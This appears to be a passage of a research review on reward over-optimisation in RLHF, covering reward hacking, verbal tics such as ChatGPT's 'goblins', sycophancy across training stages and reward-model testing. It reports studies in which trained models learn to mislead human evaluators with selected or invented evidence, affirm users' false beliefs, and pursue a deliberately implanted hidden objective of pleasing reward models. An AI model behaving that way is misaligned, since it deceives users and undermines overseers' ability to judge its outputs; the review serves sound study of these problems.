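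If r is 0.8, χ² is 1, and the learned reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, then the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is 0.4 instead, the right-hand side is slightly below zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The policy might have got worse, but the theorem doesn't show that it has.

The guarantee weakens quickly as optimisation under the usual KL objective gets stronger. If learned scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the exact solution at β = 1 raises the learned reward by 1 and has a χ² of 1.7. The bound is then positive only if the correlation r is above 0.65. At β = 0.5, r has to exceed 0.96, and at smaller values of β it must be practically perfect. Developers also need some measure of true quality to estimate r. The theorem therefore supports mild optimisation with a good reward model, but hardly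 applies to the strong optimisation that the view is about.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own RLHF experiment again used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. These penalties were the best according to the true reward, which a developer would not have. The researchers also decided against training a policy directly on the larger reward model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

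### A counsellor that says "Okay" and stories about the galaxy

Gao and colleagues' experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial standard of truth. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a recent 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and two realistic tasks. In one, the policy replied to patients as a counsellor, and the reward model had learned from preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from readers' choices. A separate benchmark for each task, scored by an AI judge, measured quality.

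The reward score rose throughout 200 steps of training on the reward model alone, but the counselling and story benchmark scores peaked and then fell. By the end, the counselling score had dropped from its peak of 3.69 to 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 6, and the story score from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100.

The policy's answers had become very uniform. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Psychologists are unlikely to want most replies to start the same way, and readers are unlikely to want every story set in space. Some of them may have liked an informal opening or a grand setting in the answers they compared, but comparing two answers to one prompt can't show how tiresome such a feature would be if it appeared in every answer.

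This may explain much of the counselling decline. The benchmark averages five criteria, and about half the drop from the peak came from the one covering natural language, repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Clinical accuracy and competence fell by only 0.12.

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, marked to show which ones the reward model scored above average for their prompt. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring answers and describes any it finds in a form that a judge can check on a single answer. After checking for duplicates, Dynalize adds at most one new penalty to the list each time. A smaller model then tests every answer against the whole list, and each habit it detects lowers the answer's reward by 0.5 points. Dynalize removes a penalty once sampled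 answers no longer trigger it.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties, for habits such as asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, and explaining the science behind an exercise nobody had asked about. The story run produced 15, including one for circular dialogue that only sounds profound. The word "okay" spread as it had before, until a penalty explicitly covered it.

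| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, final | Stories, peak | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalised policies ended with lower reward scores but better answers than the unpenalised ones. Their peak performance was also better, so stopping the unpenalised run at the right moment would not have matched it. Even so, their scores on both benchmarks fell slightly after peaking. At the end of training, more than 90% of the unpenalised policy's counselling replies showed at least one of the listed habits. The average was over four per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

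The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which might have favoured the penalised policy. However, two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and put that policy ahead by similar or larger margins. A more serious limitation is that the main comparison is with training on the reward model alone, not with a stronger KL penalty. The method also relies on a language model to identify bad habits, and it can penalise a habit only after it has become visible.

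In one of two further experiments on the counselling task, the policy held a conversation of several turns with a simulated patient, so the reward model could see earlier replies and might have scored repetition lower. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

In the other, Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred answer had none of the listed habits and had also scored highly under the old reward model, while the rejected answer to the same prompt showed at least one of the habits. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the test set, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on the retrained model, the benchmark score again peaked and declined while the reward rose, and the habits that emerged were mostly different from the earlier ones.

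The view predicts this result more clearly than either of the simpler explanations does. But the result comes from a single round of repair on a single task, and a second or third round might reveal fewer errors, or less harmful ones.

### Answers that persuade people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a gold reward model leaves out a second possible gap, between what evaluators choose and what they would want if they had noticed everything. A policy that exploits mistakes the reward model shares with people is harder to catch than one that exploits the reward model's private mistakes, because the latter may write nonsense that any reader would reject.

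Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the second kind. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of such arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests instead of using a learned reward, to imitate what evaluators did in a pilot study. People then judged answers from the models before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

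The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were barely more often correct. The table shows how much worse the evaluators became at judging them.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
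| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question had only two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random. With the same reward from judged arguments, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after, on questions that the model got wrong both times. The trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

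Nobody had asked the models to behave this way. The people whose judgements trained the reward model for arguments had no time limit, so the misleading arguments can't simply reflect hurried labelling. However, more time would probably have helped the evaluators in the experiment, and Wen and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards. The results also don't distinguish the view discussed here from the view that models learn what evaluators prefer. If people find a well-built false argument convincing, a reward model that copied them perfectly would reward it too.

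### Separate habits or a general aim

All of this could happen without the policy representing its evaluator. For example, if answers that open with "Okay" happen to score slightly higher, training makes such openings more common. Each habit would then be learned separately, and removing one would not affect the rest. Alternatively, a policy might learn that an evaluator scores its answers, form some idea of what the evaluator likes, and write accordingly. It could then exploit a bias that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

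Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a model of the latter kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained it on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. So a language model can acquire a general aim of pleasing a reward model and use knowledge from ordinary text to pursue it. Because the researchers built that aim in, the experiment does not show whether normal RLHF would produce it.

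Baldo and colleagues' results look more like separate habits than a general aim of pleasing the judge. A writer with a good idea of what a judge enjoys would presumably adapt to the prompt, and putting "galactic" into almost every story is a poor strategy for getting high scores from any judge except this one reward model. The new habits under the retrained reward model don't require a general aim either, since trial and error would find them.

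One of their observations is harder to interpret. The prompts for the stories came from a Reddit forum, and the share of the policy's reasoning that named the forum grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning. Perhaps thinking about the forum helped the policy write stories that the forum's readers like. Baldo and colleagues treat the mentions as another repeated pattern that had spread from the answers to the reasoning. A better test would adapt the experiment by Marks and colleagues to a policy trained only with ordinary RLHF. Researchers could tell the policy about a bias it had never been rewarded for and see whether its answers changed.

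### Training that shows no decline

Plenty of preference training does no visible harm. Lambert points out that the preference stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following as well as chat, and that Olmo 3's and SmolLM 3's developers report similar gains. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalised policies performed better after training than before. Lamparth and colleagues saw no change in confidence or accuracy in their runs without a length penalty.

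A defender of the view can reply that the curves all rise before they fall, and that these runs stopped before the fall. Developers also choose which version of a model to release, and they tend to pick one from before any decline. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team chose a version that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that scored higher on chat benchmarks with AI judges. Qwen's developers also reported in 2023 that DPO made benchmark results worse, even though it improved people's ratings.

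The reply is fair, but it makes the view almost impossible to refute. If "hard enough" means "until it fails", no successful run can count against the view. It is testable only with an estimate of where the peak lies. Gao and colleagues' formulas give one for their models, and for the counselling task we know that 200 steps were too many. For most commercial models, outsiders know neither the distance from the reference policy nor the scale of the reward, so they cannot tell whether a model's habits come from training past the peak or were already spreading while its answers were still improving.

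## The view that styles come from the starting model and from reused outputs

Some habits may already be common in a model before reinforcement learning begins. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviours more or less frequent, so a style more likely comes from pretraining or from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Other language models wrote many of those examples and may have passed on their habits. The reward model also starts out as a pretrained language model and may keep some of that model's biases.

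A style earns no reward if the policy never produces it during training, although in theory strong enough optimisation can make almost any rewarded style common, however rare it was at the start. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a consistent result on mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of training with checkable rewards, a model did better than its starting version when each had 16 attempts at a problem, but worse when each had 256. Training seems to have made the model quicker to use solutions it could already find, but also made it lose some rarer ones.

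### Deference before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured deference in three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. One benchmark tested whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disputed it, another whether it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and a third whether its advice protected the user's self-image. The table gives the percentage of deferential answers.

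| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Disputed answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Disputed answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
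| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. But percentage points can understate a change when scores are already high. On the opinion benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised Tülu 3's odds of agreeing with the user from 2.6 to 5.6, and preference training raised them to 11.5, so each stage roughly doubled the odds. However, this was the largest of the four increases from preference training.

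In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every pretrained model moved towards that answer, and a professor's claim had more effect than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order.

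By contrast, the tendency to give way in conversation developed mostly after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, while every model with further training gave them up more often. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce this. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most often, and preference training reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 family the problem grew at every stage. The table's high scores for pretrained models on disputed answers don't necessarily conflict with this, because Yang and colleagues' users also gave reasons and citations, and pretrained models often produced malformed replies.

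Other traits also seem to form early. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though it does not extend the claim to other model families. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two public datasets and measured its stance on immigration. On WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. On Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Each shift was in the direction the dataset itself leaned, as 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

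These results show when a trait appears, but they don't rule out evaluators' preferences as its original source. ChatGPT had been through RLHF before it wrote the WildChat answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their models, since much of the fine-tuning data came from leading models that had already been through preference training.

### What a reward model keeps from pretraining

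Two developers can train reward models on identical comparisons and still get different rewards. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". Across 27 negative questions, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

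The researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings, to separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In other runs, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons and found that it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

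This fits the earlier point that comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined, since the starting model's biases can determine the reward where the data do not. But the experiments cover only values expressed in single words, and Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models. It is still unknown whether reward models also inherit a bias towards firm or deferential prose.

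### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a style that began with a reward, spread to prompts where the reward did not apply, and then appeared in a later model's training data.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

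The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. In the system prompt for this option, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

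The prompt partly explained the habit, but OpenAI suspected that training had strengthened it. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI did not say how large the difference was or whether people or AI judges had supplied the underlying preferences.

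Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop that could reinforce the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
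4. Developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were appropriate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

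Once developers reuse answers in this way, removing the reward no longer removes the style, because the next model starts with the increase that the reward caused in the previous one. The case is less clear evidence that fine-tuning data alone brought the goblins back. OpenAI did not say whether it was still using the faulty reward when it trained GPT-5.5, and it did not publish a comparison with a version trained on filtered data.

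Filtering may be less effective for other traits. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. It examines traits that Gemini had picked up from such data, including negative emotion and confusion about dates. A deferential tone is also harder to search for than the word "goblin".

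### Why a reward spreads to other prompts

The exact solution treats each prompt separately, so goblins would have become more common only under the Nerdy prompt, where the reward favoured them. But a real policy uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others.

Suppose the log-odds of a goblin appearing in an answer are s without the Nerdy prompt and s + n with it. Raising either s or n makes goblins more likely in Nerdy answers, so if both are equally easy to change, training on the reward raises them by the same amount. If training then triples the odds in Nerdy answers, half of the increase in log-odds comes from s, and the odds without the prompt rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. OpenAI saw nearly equal proportional increases with and without the prompt, which would mean that almost all of the change was in s.

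The KL penalty does little to prevent this when the style is rare. If goblins go from appearing in one in 10,000 answers to ordinary prompts to three in 10,000, the KL divergence on those prompts rises by only about 0.0001. Developers could confine the style to one personality by also training on ordinary prompts where goblins lower the reward, but they would first have to know about the goblins.

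Supervised fine-tuning has similar side effects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, discuss models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow sets of examples. As their title suggests, a general change in behaviour can be easier to produce than one limited to the training task. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to work out what the training data were about.

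### Warmth and agreement with false beliefs

Changing a model's style can also make it more deferential, without any further preference training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone while preserving their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

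The tests covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the message expressed emotion as well. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

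Fine-tuning in general does not explain this, because three of the models stayed about as accurate or improved after training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link between warmth and agreement may come from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. It may also come from earlier preference training, if evaluators rewarded warmth over correctness. The results can't distinguish these explanations because all five models had been tuned as chat assistants before the experiment. Repeating it on models that have only been pretrained would help. If warm fine-tuning still made them more deferential, preference training could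 not have created the link in those models, though it might still strengthen it in others.

### What preference training adds

The clearest evidence that style is not purely inherited comes from comparing the same model immediately before and after preference training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for OLMo 2, whose preference training used DPO. The average number of bold passages per response rose from about 1.1 to 6.1, and replies to short greetings such as "Hello" grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning had already finished, so it cannot explain these increases.

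Evidence on vocabulary is less direct. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the pretrained and chat versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model continue scientific abstracts. The chat version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often. They then asked people to choose between abstracts of similar length and content, one of which had more of the words the chat version favoured. People chose that one 52.4% of the time.

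That preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. At β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured style by only 2.6, and an 84-fold increase would require a β of about 0.02. The comparison is rough because the abstracts differed in many words. The two Llama versions also differ in supervised fine-tuning, which may account for some of the increase. Juzek and Ward considered this explanation unlikely because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning causes word overuse.

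The contents of preference data may explain why different traits seem to form at different stages. In two widely used datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in features such as length and tone. Training on these pairs barely changed the models' stances, as the reward-gap formula predicts when the gap in stance is near zero. When they built pairs with opposing stances on the same question, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points. PPO hardly changed it at the standard setting but changed it more with a smaller β. Preference training can therefore change a trait established by supervised fine-tuning if the paired answers differ in that trait and optimisation is strong enough.

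Results also vary between models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each training stage narrowed the range of stories that OLMo 2 models wrote. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning reduced the range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that quirks from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning sometimes grew and sometimes weakened in later stages, with no clear pattern, but generally persisted.

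Preference training can also pass on the habits of the models that wrote the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users more than doubled in OLMo 3 7B during DPO. The increase was even larger when training used only the comparisons from delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and labels the stronger model's answer as the winner. Yang and colleagues found only small increases for the same model, but the model's scores in their tests were already between 60% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning, so they could not have doubled.

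This could happen without anyone preferring deference. Suppose the stronger model defers to users in 30% of its answers and the weaker one in 10%. In pairs where only one answer is deferential, that answer wins 79% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.35. Across two base models and training pipelines, the researchers found that the logarithm of the ratio between the stronger and weaker models' rates of deference predicted how deferential the trained model became.

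### Telling the sources apart

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considered possible causes of word overuse, but the information needed to choose between them was not public. Researchers can now use open models to vary the causes separately. They could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on answers written by people and another on answers from a chat model trained with RLHF. They would then use preference training to make two versions of each copy, one with the original labels and one with labels that do not favour the style in question.

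If the style appeared only after fine-tuning on the chat model's answers, regardless of which labels were used afterwards, reused outputs would be the likely source. If it appeared only with the original labels, the likely source would be the preference data. A style that appeared in all four versions would point to pretraining or to something the fine-tuning sets had in common. In a more limited test, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly different datasets activated a pattern inside each model that they had linked to deference. A set of human-written answers activated it less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did. This is weak evidence that machine-written answers are more deferential, because the datasets also cover different subjects.

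The preference data would need a further control, because the labels can reflect either what evaluators like or which model produced the better answers. Drawing both answers in each pair from the same model would remove systematic differences between models. If evaluators still chose the deferential answer more often when other qualities were equal, the labels would reflect the evaluators' own preference for deference.

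## Does testing the reward model predict how the policy will behave?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to find a reward model's faults before they use it. How well this works depends on where a learned style comes from. If it comes from evaluators' preferences or from confounded comparisons, the reward model already gives it higher scores before policy training begins, and comparing the scores of answers with and without the style should reveal this. If strong optimisation causes the fault, the answers that would expose it may not exist until training produces them. If the style comes from the starting model, the policy can have it even when the reward model is neutral towards it.

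### How developers test reward models

Most tests measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, the audit set. For each prompt, the reward model scores a better answer and one or more worse ones, and it passes if the better answer gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users' conversations with chatbots. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. Prompts in a sixth group have several right answers, such as a request for a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model's scores must differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on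 the original RewardBench.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests for style bias more directly. It includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive length or formatting, so a reward model that relies on those features will prefer the worse answer.

Such tests can find a bias someone has thought to look for, as the tests of hedged answers did. But other models wrote the answers in the audit set, whereas in training the reward model scores the policy's own answers, which change as the policy learns.

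Razin and colleagues measured how much the choice of answers matters. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy itself rather than from a public dataset. A stronger reward model supplied all the labels and was treated as the ground truth. The table shows three of the five models.

| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public answers |
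|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who tested only on the public answers would pick the reward model in the bottom row, which is the least accurate on the answers it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

### What benchmark scores have predicted

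Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from a Tülu 3 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers on seven standard tests. *RM-Bench* reports a similar relationship for mathematics and code. We should expect this because best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, and accuracy measures ranking.

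Reinforcement learning is harder to predict. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. The table shows four of the results. (The two right-hand columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

| Model the reward model was built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
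|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned | Tülu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The top two reward models were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, but started from different models. The one built from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark and at best-of-16, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. Training for too long does not explain this, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. Weakening the KL penalty did not help either. Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the reward model's starting point and the policy, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Reward models trained on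 prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse than matched ones, but the gap was smaller. It is not clear why a mismatch does so much damage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, but did not show that this explains the result.

The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, including some the researchers had deliberately made by reversing the preference labels. But matched reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. How well the benchmark appears to predict policy results therefore depends heavily on which reward models a study includes. The correlation between the two scores is +0.72 across all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three worst, because the highest scorers happened to be mismatched. Neither figure is a good estimate for reward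 models in general. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own starting model rather than download the reward model itself.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters and concluded that improving the reward model brought surprisingly small gains. People often cite it for another result, that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) trained the policy with the lowest average across later tests. A reward model that scored 73.6 trained the policy with the highest average. But as Lamparth and colleagues point out, the four averages lay within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the 70-billion-parameter reward models used a smaller KL coefficient. The results are therefore poor evidence that a better score makes a worse policy, and better evidence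 for the paper's own conclusion.

The more systematic studies find a link of varying strength between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each one, and judged the results by the other reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the policy's success was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (0.67 with a moderate KL penalty). Collecting more answers per prompt for the test raised the correlation by only about 0.05. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), the correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A "harm-aware" version of accuracy, which accounts for whether a ranking error is likely to harm training, did better than ordinary accuracy but also stayed below 0.4.

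All of these studies measure whether the policy improves overall. The evidence on particular styles is thinner and mixed. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the sign of the reward gap predicted whether best-of-N would make a model more deferential. But in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a reward model known to penalise doubt did not change the policy's confidence.

### Tiny errors and tiny gaps

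A test can fail to predict the policy in more than one way, so a weak correlation does not by itself support the view that strong optimisation is to blame. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Lukas Fluri and colleagues that a low average error in the reward model does not in general guarantee a good policy. The average weights each answer by how common it is in the test data, and optimisation changes those frequencies.

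Suppose that ordinary answers are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in 10,000 contains invented details and is worth 0, but the reward model gives it a 3. The average error on the reference policy's answers is only 0.0003, and an audit set of 2,000 of those answers has an 82% chance of containing none with invented details. In the exact solution at β = 0.5, invented details appear in about 0.5% of answers. At β = 0.2 they appear in 69%, and at β = 0.1 in nearly all of them. The reward model and its test score are the same in all three cases, but the frequency of invented details depends on how strongly the policy is optimised.

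Razin and colleagues' result about slow training covers the opposite case, an accurate reward model that hardly improves the policy. Suppose a policy, asked for the capital of Vanuatu, names Port Vila and Luganville equally often and almost never answers with a recipe. Here are two reward models for it:

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Port Vila | 1 | 1 |
| Luganville | 0.99 | −1 |
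| A recipe | −1 | 0 |

Reward model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 gets one of the three pairs wrong, because it scores the recipe above Luganville. But the policy almost never writes recipes. It nearly always answers Port Vila or Luganville, and the gap between the scores for those two answers is 200 times as large under reward model 2. At the start of training, reward model 2 therefore pushes the policy towards Port Vila 200 times as hard. Under reward model 1, even the exact solution at β = 0.1 would only raise the share of Port Vila from 50% to 52.5%. Both sets of scores run from −1 to 1, so putting the two reward models on the same overall scale would not remove the difference.

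The speed of training depends on the variance of the reward among answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to one over the cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum time tenfold. To test this, they compressed the scores of the true reward without changing their order. Training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this perfectly accurate reward improved its answers much more slowly than training on the less accurate learned rewards.

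Across the six reward models in that experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Because there were only six reward models, one of them artificial, these results mainly illustrate the theory and may not generalize. They also describe only early training. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall, so accuracy matters more the longer training lasts.

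Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues confirmed this by training several starting models against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between starting models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score gave the policies' answers the most widely spread rewards, and training against it increased its reward the most, but the answers did not improve as much because the reward model was too inaccurate.

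### Why an audit set cannot show that a fix worked

Developers often test a reward model to find out whether they have removed a bias from it, such as a reward for length. Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome of such a fix by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. The fix succeeds if true quality rises and other unwanted styles stay the same. If quality rises but another unwanted style also shifts, they call it contaminated success. If another unwanted style shifts and quality does not rise, the result is bias substitution. If quality falls and other unwanted styles stay the same, the developers have over-corrected.

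Their first theorem is that no score computed on the audit set can distinguish these four outcomes in general. This holds for accuracy, win rates, style-controlled measures, and any combination of them, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the audit set.

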